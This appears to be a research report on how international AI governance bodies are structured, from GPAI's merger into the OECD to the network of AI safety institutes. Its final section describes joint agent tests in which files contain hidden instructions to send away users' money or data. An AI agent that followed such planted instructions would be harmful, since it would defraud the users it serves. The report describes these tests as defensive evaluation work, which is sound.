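# How international AI governance bodies are organised: hierarchies, networks and blended designs

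## Hierarchies, networks and blended bodies

International AI governance bodies are the organisations, expert panels and standing meetings through which governments try to manage AI together, sometimes with scientists, companies and campaign groups. Examples include a United Nations scientific panel, the network that links national AI safety institutes, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which a group of mostly advanced economies launched in 2020. In July 2025 China proposed another, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite an inventory of more than a hundred AI governance institutions. They say governments first wrote principles and ethics codes for AI and have since turned to building institutions with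 their own members and rules.

The choices open to the founders of an international AI governance body are older than AI. After the Second World War, states led by the United States built large intergovernmental organisations, which are standing bodies that states create and control, usually by treaty. Most had a big secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares meetings, manages money and carries out decisions. According to *The Modes of Global Governance* (Barnett, Pevehouse and Raustiala, 2021), the number of intergovernmental organisations grew again after the Cold War and then levelled off, while self-described networks multiplied from the mid-1970s and partnerships between governments, companies and foundations also spread. Whether this helps is disputed. More participants can bring more kinds of knowledge, but also more vetoes and a drift towards whatever the least willing will accept.

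### Hierarchy, market and network

Barnett and colleagues classify these arrangements mainly by what makes people follow the rules, and less by who takes part. In a hierarchy, those at the top give orders and can expect those below to obey, as in a state bureaucracy or an army. In a market, independent actors respond to prices and other incentives, as when governments cap carbon emissions and let firms trade permits. In a network, members who depend on each other and are formally equal negotiate their own rules and settle disputes by persuasion. Nobody can enforce those rules, so the members have to trust each other. The main international AI bodies do not steer their members through prices, so hierarchy and network are the two relevant forms.

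The three-way split owes much to the study of business. Powell (1990), in *Neither Market nor Hierarchy*, drew on craft trades, high-technology industries and regional economies to argue that networks are a workable form of organisation with features of their own. Other scholars had seen them as a halfway point between a market and a firm. Powell writes that members of a network agree to forgo the right to pursue their own interests at the expense of others (quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Forms of Economic Organization*).

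Barnett and colleagues give four reasons for calling intergovernmental organisations hierarchies: states delegate authority to them; they make rules, in hard and soft law, that apply to states and others; they are organised as bureaucracies; and they often have, or try to acquire, enough discretion to make nearly unilateral decisions. The obvious objection is that no world government exists, and that these organisations depend on authority from states and are closely controlled by a few powerful ones. Both views can be right about the same organisation. Its chief official may direct the staff as firmly as a minister directs a department and still have almost no power over the member governments.

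None of the three forms exists in a pure state. Barnett and colleagues treat them as ideal types, simplified models to compare real cases against. They also claim that networks seldom work without some hierarchy behind them, which they call the "shadow of hierarchy". Aid agencies, for instance, look like a network of independent organisations, but the states and international organisations that fund them can bring them into line by threatening to withdraw the money. If the claim holds, networks that run wholly on their own are rare, and comparing blended bodies with pure networks in practice means comparing bodies with more central control to bodies with less.

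### Three ways to run a network

A network still needs someone to call the meetings. In *Modes of Network Governance*, Provan and Kenis (2008) looked at how networks manage this, and their vocabulary is now common. They define a network as three or more legally independent organisations that work together towards a shared goal as well as their own goals, and they distinguish three ways of running one.

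Under shared governance, the members run the network together, without a separate office. They have roughly equal power over network decisions, and nobody in particular represents the network as a whole. Partnerships among firms to develop a product often work this way.

A network may instead have a lead organisation, a member that also coordinates the rest. Key decisions go through it, and it may pay the administrative costs itself. In a community policing network, the police department usually leads. The lead organisation has more power than the other members, and the network's goals may be close to its own.

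The remaining option is a network administrative organisation, a separate office that only coordinates and provides none of the members' services. It may be a single facilitator, or it may have a director, staff and a board that includes some or all of the members. Provan and Kenis cite two networks of wood-processing firms, each guided by a nonprofit office.

Only networks with shared governance have no centre. A blended body joins a centre that has authority or staff to a network of independent members or experts, so a network with a staffed office is a blended body even if the office is small. A network with a lead organisation also has a centre, to the extent that the other members let that organisation decide for them.

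Much of the appeal of a central body is that it reduces the number of links members must maintain. If ten members govern themselves jointly and each deals directly with every other, they need 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 links. If they work through a separate office, they need only ten, one for each member. If one of the ten leads, they need nine. Twenty members need 190 links to deal with each other directly and 20 to work through an office, while the 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528 and 193. Provan and Kenis call this growth exponential, though the number of direct links actually grows roughly with the square of the membership. They suspect that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, a figure they take from research on small groups.

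If ten governments communicate only through a central office, they need fewer channels, but they may still disagree. They also give up some of the control over the network's direction that they would keep under shared governance.

Applying this scheme to governments also calls for care because Provan and Kenis built it largely from health services, local agencies and business alliances, and they put forward propositions for others to test. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a later review of the empirical studies that cite them, found that researchers had widely adopted the vocabulary but that the theory needed further development and testing. The three forms are safe to use as descriptions, but using them to predict which design suits a group of states is reasoning by analogy.

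### Two meanings of "blended"

The word "blended", or "hybrid", can describe either a single body or a whole field. In a blended body, for example, a council of governments might set the budget while outside experts whom the council cannot command do the scientific work. In a blended field, hierarchical organisations and loose networks work on the same issue. If no body in the field has authority over the others, scholars call it a regime complex, and they now usually describe AI governance that way.

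Barnett and colleagues mostly report blending within whole fields. Contributors to their volume find it in security, global health, emergency relief and postwar reconstruction. Different forms can also handle different parts of governing an issue, which involves identifying the problem, providing a forum to negotiate rules, putting the rules into practice, monitoring compliance and enforcing it. In trade, according to one chapter, hierarchies still dominate rule-making, while networks have become more common in monitoring whether states comply.

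This report uses "blended body" for a single organisation and "regime complex" for a wider mixture of organisations. Evidence that a regime complex works well does not show that a blended body would. If a treaty organisation and three informal networks together handle a problem well, the reason might be the division of labour between them, which merging all four into one body could destroy. Founders also have far more control over their own organisation's charter than over the organisations around it.

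### Five questions to ask of any body

A body's name is a poor guide to how it works. A "network" may have one dominant member, and an "organisation" may need unanimity to decide anything. The answers to five questions are a better guide.

1. Who decides? In an intergovernmental organisation this is formally the plenary, the meeting of all member governments, but a smaller council, a host government or a group of experts may settle particular matters.
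2. Can a member be bound against its will? Majority voting can bind the members who lose the vote. Consensus gives everyone a veto, and a voluntary pledge binds nobody. Following the rules of a network is purely voluntary, as Provan and Kenis put it, so this question divides hierarchy from network more sharply than any other.
3. Who directs the staff? A secretariat that answers to all the members at once is in a different position from officials on loan from one government, or from an office inside a lead organisation that can give it other work.
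4. Who pays, and can stop paying? Money may give control where the charter gives none. It also bears on whether the body lasts. In one case in six, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an international organisation dies after a member state withdraws. They argue that a single departure rarely kills, because the remaining members adapt or band together, whereas several can take away a large share of the funding and leadership.
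5. Who besides governments has a seat by right? Companies, academics and civil society groups can be full members, participants without a vote, or advisers on a government's delegation. A body is multi-stakeholder when it gives them a formal seat alongside governments. An invitation is weaker than a seat, since whoever sent it can stop sending it.

A governance body is often a hierarchy in some respects and a network in others. It might have a director who commands a staff of fifty, a plenary that acts only by consensus, and scientists who write its reports without taking instructions from either. Such a body manages its staff as a hierarchy but deals with its members as a network. Members with equal votes can also have unequal influence. If one government pays most of the budget, the others may hesitate to support proposals that would lead it to withdraw its funding.

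### What counts as good performance

Barnett and colleagues report "only hung juries" on whether any one form is better than the others. Clear gains in effectiveness were rare in their cases, and their contributors did not all define effectiveness the same way.

Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2015), in *The Performance of International Organizations*, offer a way to keep the meanings apart. Output is what a body produces: its rules, policies and programmes. Outcome is the change in behaviour that follows when others put those rules into practice. Impact is the effect on the underlying problem. Their example is an environmental organisation that passes a resolution to protect an endangered species. The resolution is the output, the steps that governments take to carry it out are the outcome, and the impact is what happens to the number of animals. For an AI body the chain might run from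 a published testing method, through the developers who adopt it, to fewer dangerous failures in use. (Some political scientists say "outcome" for what Tallberg and colleagues call impact, so two studies that both report on outcomes may have measured different things.)

Tallberg and colleagues prefer to measure output for practical reasons. An organisation's output is closely tied to its own actions, so one can credit or blame it with some confidence. Decisions on different subjects are also easier to compare than outcomes such as whale populations and human rights. Those outcomes depend on many other causes. Abuses may continue in a country for reasons that a human rights committee cannot affect, however well it trains observers and supports victims. The argument is sound within its limits, and they acknowledge that although a body probably needs to produce something to solve problems, even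 a large output may not solve any.

Counting reports or decisions is a weak test even of output. Some organisations issue one declaration a year after a summit, while others pass hundreds of decisions, so Tallberg and colleagues recommend weighting the totals by factors such as text length and number of meetings. Totals can also miss change, since an organisation may adapt by producing different things rather than more of them, as Gray (2026) points out in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University. Output also distorts measures of compliance, because members will comply with nearly everything a body asks of them if it asks little.

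An organisation can outlive its usefulness, so survival is an imperfect measure of success, even though it seems objective and varies between organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, report 200 deaths among the 534 organisations in a widely used dataset. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified about 52% of a sample of international economic organisations since 1950 as alive and functioning, about 10% as essentially dead, and nearly 38% as "zombies" that merely endured. If a study of that sample treated survival as success, about four in ten of its successes would be zombies.

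Gray argues in the 2026 brief that a stagnant organisation has not necessarily failed, because continuing to meet preserves its legal authority, institutional memory and channels of coordination for a better political moment. Organisations can also transform, as Gray says the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation did when it became the OECD, today a group of mostly rich economies. A list that records only when organisations were founded or dissolved would miss such changes.

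Ratings by donor governments come closer to a judgement of quality. *How effective and accountable are international development organizations?* (Lall, 2023) describes ratings of 54 development organisations on 51 indicators between 2008 and 2018. The governments of Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom produced the ratings, along with the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), a group of large donor states. They used surveys, project evaluations and public consultations to score areas such as delivery of results and financial management.

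These are still records of what donors believe. The raters agree with one another only moderately. *The Financial Consequences of Rating International Institutions* (Lall, 2021) reports an average correlation of 0.45 between their summary scores, so one rater's score accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in another's. Even that overstates the agreement between independent judges, because Denmark built its ratings from the British and MOPAN ones, and the Netherlands drew partly on the same two. Strong ratings also don't reliably lead to more funding. The UN refugee agency and the European Development Fund both got strong ratings, but average contributions to the first more than doubled while contributions to the second fell. Lall argues that donors act on ratings mainly where they could easily send the money elsewhere and where the organisation has close working alliances with other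 bodies. The collection also ends in 2018, two years before GPAI began, and all the organisations in it have a broad development purpose.

All of these measures share a problem that better data would not remove. Gutner and Thompson (2010), in *The politics of IO performance*, call it the "eye of the beholder" problem. Members of the International Whaling Commission disagree about its record according to whether they hunt whales. When the United States went to war in Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval, some observers concluded that the Council was irrelevant and others that it was working properly. An organisation's evaluation of itself does not solve the problem, because its staff have past decisions to justify and funders to please. A weak organisation may also suit its most important members, which helps to explain why some organisations survive despite performing poorly.

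### How formal the AI bodies are

The available comparison of AI bodies covers their structure, not their results. Guey and colleagues coded fifteen instruments and institutions from public documents and scored each from 0 to 5 for formalisation. A case earned a point for every one of five features it had: voting rules, a budget, a secretariat, a defined membership and a public charter.

| Case | What it is | Score |
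|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regional law | 5 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Partnership of governments | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | Recommendation | 4 |
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Treaty | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Network of national institutes | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Intergovernmental forum and expert panel | 3 |
| UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics | Recommendation | 3 |
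| G7 Hiroshima Process | Code of conduct | 3 |
| Bletchley AI Safety Summit | Summit and declaration | 2 |
| Seoul AI Summit | Summit and declaration | 2 |
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance | Regional guidance | 2 |
| African Union AI Strategy | Regional strategy | 2 |
| WAICO | Proposed organisation | 1 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese declaration | 1 |
| BRICS Statement on AI governance | Leaders' statement | 1 |

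Only four of the rows cover standing bodies or plans for one (GPAI, the safety institutes' network, the UN's forum and scientific panel, and WAICO), and the rest cover texts. For binding laws and treaties, the score reflects the institutions that put the text into effect, so the AI Act's 5 describes institutions in Brussels and the member states. The two UN bodies share a single score although they do different jobs. WAICO's 1 dates from June 2026, when it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose but no treaty. Guey and colleagues have not yet tested whether other coders would reach the same scores, so a one-point gap is not good evidence of a real difference.

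The score also leaves out most of the answers to the five questions. It shows that a body has voting rules and a budget, but not whether a vote can bind the losers or who could cut off the money. A network of equals that set up a small office, adopted a charter, collected fees, agreed to decide by consensus and kept a list of its members would score 5 out of 5, even though nobody in it could give an order to anyone outside the office.

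## The Global Partnership on AI and its merger into the OECD

GPAI is one of the few international AI bodies old enough to have a track record. It has the highest formalisation score of any standing body in that table, but it lasted only four years in its original form. Canada and France planned it, fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020, and its ministers merged it with the OECD's AI work in July 2024.

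### From a climate-style panel to a partnership

In June 2018 Canada and France called for an international study group on AI that could become a "global point of reference" for research results and good practice (Government of Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Six months later, at a G7 conference, the two governments announced a mandate for the group, which they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments and scientists assess climate research. Under the mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would write reports at its members' request and "conduct analysis in order to guide AI policy development".

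In May 2019 France's digital minister was still working to bring in more countries, "especially within the G7", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019).

Andrew Wyckoff, who until July 2023 ran the OECD directorate that housed GPAI's secretariat, gives an insider's account of what followed in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). Every G7 member except the United States backed the panel at the 2019 summit in Biarritz. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the design and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change, so the "panel" became a "partnership". The United States also supported having the OECD as host and the OECD's AI Principles, a non-binding standard from 2019, as the foundation.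 (Wyckoff is not reliable on every date. He puts Canada's G7 presidency in 2017, and it fell in 2018.)

The partnership's founding members were the European Union and fourteen countries, among them India, Mexico and Singapore. By March 2024 it had 29 members, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Wyckoff, who criticises much else about the partnership, calls this growth its most demonstrable success.

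### Who did what in the original partnership

GPAI operated under terms of reference that created no legal obligations. The version that ministers approved in November 2022, *Terms of Reference* (2022), gave final authority to a council of all the member governments. Ministers met as the council once a year, and officials met three times a year. Two-thirds of the members could pass a proposal over a member's objection. The ministers admitted new members and chose the themes for the year. The officials appointed the experts, approved the projects and the budget, and could direct the secretariat and the expert centres.

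Below the council, a steering committee of twelve prepared the yearly work plan. Governments held six seats and experts held the other six, with one each for science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations, and one for the experts' elected chair. A contested decision needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, so the governments needed the support of at least two experts to pass one.

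All the experts belonged to a Multistakeholder Expert Group, which had about 150 members in 2023. They served renewable three-year terms without pay from GPAI and did not represent their employers or countries. Each government could nominate up to three experts, and other people could nominate themselves. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), 56% came from science, 21% from industry, 8% from civil society and 2% from trade unions, with the rest from governments and international organisations.

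The experts carried out their projects in four working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Each group elected its own co-chairs, proposed its own projects and took sole responsibility for what it published. Expert centres gave the groups administrative help. The *Activity Report* (2025) of CEIMIA, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, covers the year to March 2024 and describes how the centres split this work. CEIMIA supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and a centre at Inria, France's national institute for digital research, supported the other two. In December 2023 the members added a third centre, at a public research institute in Tokyo, for work on generative AI.

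The secretariat was a separate office at the OECD in Paris. It served the council and the steering committee, and the terms of reference barred it from "any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. GPAI therefore had one staff for its governments and others for its experts, with different employers and funding sources.

### Two AI programmes under one roof

The OECD ran its own AI work while hosting GPAI's secretariat. Its top decision-making body is a council of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission (OECD, 2024). The Digital Policy Committee, which dates from 1982 and took that name in 2024, sits under the council. A Working Party on AI Governance, made up of government officials, supports the committee. Outside specialists contribute through the ONE AI expert network, which by 2024 had six groups on subjects such as AI incidents, risk and accountability,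 and the climate effects of computing.

Many governments were receiving advice from two sets of AI experts and paying for two secretariats, because 22 of GPAI's 28 member countries also belonged to the OECD.

The immediate cause of the merger was the expiry in December 2023 of a memorandum with Canada and France under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat. In a concept note on the merger, GPAI (2024) reports that members failed to negotiate a replacement and extended the old arrangement by six months, but it does not give the reason for the failure. A working group that began with eighteen governments met five times between January and May 2024 and proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.

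The council of officials chose the joint body in March. It approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement expired, to object. Science|Business (2024) reported that President Macron and Prime Minister Trudeau had met privately about GPAI at the June G7 summit, and called the outcome an unexpected end to a very ambitious plan. Ministers announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 July.

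OECD (2024) put the new membership at 44 countries, up from 28. The additional sixteen were OECD countries that had never joined GPAI and became members through the merger.

### The five questions, before and after

| Question | Original GPAI (2022 terms) | Merged GPAI (2024 plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A council of all members, on plans that a committee of governments and experts prepared | A plenary of all members, which meets at least twice a year; ministers give general direction |
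| Can a member be bound against its will? | Two-thirds could outvote it, but membership carried no legal obligations | No; members decide by consensus |
| Who directs the staff? | The council guided a secretariat that the OECD employed; the centres had their own managers | The OECD runs the secretariat under its own rules, on a work programme that the plenary sets |
| Who pays? | Members, in equal voluntary shares, for the secretariat; Canada and France for basic project costs | The OECD's core budget, plus €20,000 a year from each member that does not pay into it; host countries still fund the centres |
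| Who besides governments has a seat by right? | Experts, with half the votes on the steering committee | Business, civil society, unions, technical experts and the centres, as observers without a vote |

The merger made GPAI more hierarchical in its staffing and funding, but less so in its decision-making. Governments could previously be outvoted, but now any one of them can block a decision, including the admission of a new member. A steering group has replaced the old committee. The experts' working groups have seats on it, as do the centres, which had none before, but it can only prepare proposals.

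The merger cost the experts some of their freedom to publish as well as their votes. Before it, a working group could publish its findings on its own responsibility, with a disclaimer. A report now needs the plenary's approval, given by consensus, to carry the GPAI name. Experts may still publish outside the official programme under an "affiliated" brand, after members have had three weeks to comment, but the common budget will not pay for that work. These restrictions make the merged body less like the independent source of analysis that Canada and France described in 2018 than the old one was. In return, the experts' work goes straight to the officials who draft OECD recommendations.

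Six GPAI members did not belong to the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The merger plan puts them on an "equal footing" with the other members in every GPAI decision. India can therefore block a GPAI report, but it has no seat on the OECD's council. GPAI's budget is only part of the OECD's overall budget, and nearly all of it has to come from the OECD's core budget, because the six members' fees, at €20,000 each, would total about €120,000 a year.

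### The Brookings diagnosis

In his Brookings article, Wyckoff traces GPAI's troubles to its structure, budget and mission. He is well informed but also an interested party. He directed the OECD's science and technology work from 2009 to 2023, and his directorate hosted GPAI, according to his curriculum vitae (Brookings, *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, 2023). He also oversaw the creation of the OECD's working party on AI, according to his Brookings biography (*Andrew Wyckoff*). His article praises the OECD's expert network, faults GPAI, which competed with that network for experts' time, and predicts that the merger will fix GPAI's problems. Much of his account can be checked against documents he did not write.

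Wyckoff argues that Canada and France wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. They set up the centres in Montreal and Paris, which oversaw the working groups and the expert group. Other governments and the OECD had no clear way to contribute, so they never felt that the partnership was theirs.

On paper this is wrong, because the council could direct the centres and approve or refuse every project, but a good deal of what happened in practice supports him. Canada and France were the only governments party to the hosting agreement with the OECD, and they provided the basic project funding. One of CEIMIA's five strategic objectives was to showcase AI expertise from Quebec and the rest of Canada, and it tracked the share of its projects that had a Canadian partner, which was 56%. Promoting Canadian expertise is an ordinary aim for a centre that depends on Canadian money,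 but an odd one for the support staff of an international body.

Other members could still get things done when they tried. After ChatGPT's release, American officials asked the experts' chair for a quick analysis of generative AI, and in May 2023 the experts held a special meeting with governments on the subject. The members also ended the founders' control of the support work when they decided to put a centre in Tokyo, a few months before the merger.

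To attract members, GPAI's founders indicated that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Wyckoff says the resulting uncertainty about funding led to frequent staff turnover and slowed the early work. He adds that the structure made funding harder still, because it is "nearly impossible" for one government to give money to another government's centre.

CEIMIA's accounts show that foreign governments could and did fund it. The centre lists more than C$7.7 million in outside funding between its start and March 2024. Britain gave C$3.3 million for work on data justice and data trusts and C$2.1 million for a database on carbon neutrality, and Singapore gave C$1.5 million for a demonstration of privacy technology. It may have helped that CEIMIA, which had an Amazon executive as board chair, is a non-profit and not a ministry.

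But only two of the 27 members other than Canada and France appear on the list as large donors, and they gave money for projects they chose themselves, some perhaps outside GPAI's programme. Grants like these do not keep staff in place from year to year. In their 2023 report, the experts planned 25 projects for 2024, twelve of them new, and invited governments to adopt the new ones because these needed more money than Canada and France provided. The members had evidently seen the problem by November 2022, when they wrote a common project fund into the terms of reference, though the fund still lacked procedures. Wyckoff's wording is too strong, but he is right that the partnership had no dependable money for its experts.

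The merger did not solve that problem. Canada, France and Japan still pay for their own centres, and OECD officials told Science|Business that those governments would also decide what the centres do. The merger did give the official programme a budget that does not depend on these three governments.

By Wyckoff's account, GPAI's most basic fault was disagreement over its mandate. The experts thought they had joined to help make AI policy. Governments, including those of the United States and some large European countries, insisted that policy belonged to officials with formal mandates, in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use.

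GPAI's documents reflect the confusion about its role. The 2018 mandate called for analysis to guide policy. The 2022 terms limit GPAI to applying agreed principles "rather than" developing "high-level AI norms or policy". But they also task it with assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information about AI's effects, in wording close to the IPCC's, and express the hope that its projects will "help inform" policy. An expert reading these documents could reasonably expect either to inform policy or only to help apply agreed principles. In the 2023 report, the experts' chair, Inma Martinez, promised "real solutions for real problems beyond policy", but a page earlier she took credit for advice that had been used in executive orders and AI directives, without naming any.

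The charge that GPAI produced little is the hardest to check, and the one on which Wyckoff's OECD career matters most. There does not seem to be an official evaluation, so the figures come from the people who did the work. CEIMIA counts 50 deliverables from 28 projects by March 2024 and classes 34 of the deliverables as applied. The experts' report counts 18 projects as delivered in 2023, but it also carries 13 projects over from that year's plan into 2024, so "delivered" cannot always have meant finished. The two reports also give different attendance figures for the same workshop, 80 people in one and nearly 110 in the other. The totals show that GPAI was active, but not whether governments or companies used its work.

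Wyckoff concludes that anyone founding an international AI body should plan on at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years, or US$25 million to US$35 million in all. He gives no breakdown, so this is an experienced administrator's judgement rather than a costing. GPAI's members paid about €54,000 each towards the secretariat. If all 29 had paid in full, this would have raised roughly €1.6 million a year, which did not cover the centres or the projects. Wyckoff's whole directorate at the OECD had 200 staff and €20 million a year, so his estimate for a single AI body is about a quarter of the directorate's budget.

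### What the merged partnership has produced

Five months after the merger, ministers met in Belgrade. In their declaration, GPAI (2024), they promised analysis and good practice on many subjects, from employment and data protection to biotechnology and sustainable agriculture. They also confirmed that the body was still called GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

The next list is more concrete. When ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the co-chairs' summary, GPAI (2026), the work in hand included:

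- tracking of national AI policies, and live data on computing capacity and AI investment
- a reporting scheme under which companies that develop advanced AI describe how they manage its risks, following the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process
- analysis of AI agents
- a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI
- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI
- a study of AI in agriculture and other sectors

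The reporting scheme is now in its second version, and the OECD has begun publishing analyses of companies' submissions, starting with *Inside AI risk management*. The scheme comes closer than anything else on the list to affecting the firms that build advanced systems, though reporting is voluntary.

These outputs are useful, but it is hard to credit the merger with them. The policy tracker and the catalogue are both OECD.AI products, and just after the merger Wyckoff already described the OECD's collection of trustworthy AI tools as work in progress. Much of the list might exist today even if GPAI had closed in June 2024 instead of merging. The ministers in New Delhi "underlined the success" of the merger, but they were judging their own decision, and their summary offers no evidence that a government or company acted differently because of GPAI's work.

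The older style of project work continues on a smaller scale. The centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo told the same meeting about pilots, challenges and events for young people. In May 2026 the Montreal centre announced a workshop on tools for governing AI that was "associated with" GPAI (CEIMIA, *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026). The merger plan provided for this sort of label on work outside the official programme.

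By mid-2026 the partnership had 46 member countries, plus the European Union, and more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Malta and Saudi Arabia were the newest members. Egypt has since joined, according to El Balad's *مصر تنضم رسميا إلى الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Ministers read the demand for places as a sign of GPAI's growing influence, but countries may have other reasons to apply. When Croatia's government approved its application, tportal's *Hrvatska ulazi u Globalno partnerstvo za AI* described GPAI membership as one of the conditions for joining the OECD, which would give a country reason to apply even if it thought little of GPAI's reports.

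### Was the network form to blame?

The original GPAI was a blended body from the beginning, not a pure network. Its 2022 terms met all five of the criteria that Guey and colleagues score, although they credit it with only four. Its failure is therefore not evidence against multi-stakeholder panels that have no centre.

The trouble over control came from a choice about how to run the network. In Provan and Kenis's terms, the governments had an administrative office in Paris, while the experts worked through, in effect, two lead organisations, each answerable to a national funder. These centres, like many lead organisations, had goals of their own. The founders could have put the experts' support staff in the shared secretariat instead, but the terms of reference ruled that out.

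The other two faults, unsteady funding and the dispute over the mandate, had less to do with the body's form. A treaty organisation with compulsory dues would have had a steadier income, so informality was partly to blame, but members of treaty organisations can also fall behind on payments or leave. Any council whose governments disagreed with its own experts about whether the body was there to make policy would have had the same dispute over its mandate, however firm its chain of command.

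ONE AI's success, as Wyckoff describes it, makes it harder to conclude that networks don't work. ONE AI was also a network of outside experts who took orders from nobody, but it had a single support staff, an established budget and a committee of governments waiting for its results. GPAI's experts had none of these. This suggests that experts do better when they are attached to one centre than when several compete to support them. However, this compares only one pair of bodies, and the OECD had decades of experience and a much larger staff. Wyckoff may also not be impartial, since he used to run the OECD side.

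The years since 2024 cannot settle the question either, because the merger changed the staff, funding, voting rule and membership all at once, while generative AI was making governments far more interested in the subject. The working group's other option, which kept GPAI's structure but moved the secretariat out of the OECD, would have been a better test of the original design, but the members rejected it.

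## The international network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, four months after GPAI's merger. They gave it no council, secretariat or budget, all of which GPAI had. Its members are AI safety institutes (government offices that test advanced AI systems and study their risks) or offices with a similar job. Of the main AI bodies, it comes closest to a network without a centre, although a few members do far more of the work than the rest.

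### Ten members and no treaty

The network's members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out their plans to share research, work towards common testing practices, interpret test results in similar ways and help countries at all levels of development take part. The members "plan" and "intend" to do these things, often only "as appropriate", so the statement does not oblige them to act. It has no voting rule and no procedure for admitting new members. Guey and colleagues still give the network three points out of five for formalisation. Two of the points are for its public charter and defined membership, but it is unclear what the third is for.

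Guey and colleagues describe the network as led by the United States, and the American institute says it founded the network. Coordination has since moved to London. After the members met in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is also secretariat to the International AI Safety Report, describes this as its role for 2026 in its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The institute comes close to being a lead organisation, but it has no authority over the other nine members. With ten members, the network is larger than Provan and Kenis thought suitable for shared governance, and it appointed a coordinator after a year.

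The same announcement renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported it under the headline "International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'".

The ten members stayed the same, but their stated purpose narrowed. In 2024 they wanted to help governments understand AI's risks and to suggest ways of reducing them. They now say they aim to build internationally recognised ways to measure and evaluate what advanced AI can do. Since the joint tests were already mostly about method, the new name describes the network's work fairly well. However, members who agree only to measure have less reason to recommend what governments should do about the results.

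| Question | The network in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The institutes, by agreement; they have published no voting rule |
| Can a member be bound against its will? | No |
| Who directs the staff? | Each institute directs its own; the UK coordinates |
| Who pays? | Each institute pays for its own work; the founding statement creates no common budget |
| Who besides governments has a seat by right? | Nobody; companies, researchers and civil society groups attend some meetings as guests |

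When members can't agree, they leave the matter open. In February 2026 they published eight points of consensus and five open questions, including how flexible test report templates should be.

### From a maths test to a test of agents

The members have published three joint tests, the first in November 2024. In that test, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the model Llama-3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. The Americans measured 96.4% accuracy, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The three teams then exchanged code and output logs, and found that their software differed in how it picked the answer out of the model's text and in how much it let the model write. After debugging, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

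On a reading test, the same model scored 73.3 when the British institute tested it, 77.5 when the Singaporean institute did and 82.7 when the American institute did. No bug explained the gap, but the American institute had spent more time tuning its instructions to the model. A government that saw only one of these scores could have misjudged the model by nearly ten points.

The July 2025 test was the largest and covered AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Every member except the United States took part, nine in all. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led work on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

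For the fraud and leakage work, the institutes took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, one of which France contributed. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. In some tasks, a user asks for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request is harmless, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send away the user's money or data. The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight languages, giving 156 tasks per language. They tested two models as agents and used two others as judges. Seah and colleagues say they wanted a mix of sizes and of open and closed models, but they do not name the four models or credit the choice to any one institute.

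Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform and sent out the results with marking instructions. People at each institute then marked the agents' behaviour in one to three languages, and the institutes compared these marks with the judges' verdicts. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%. The judges disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 41% of cases and were usually more lenient.

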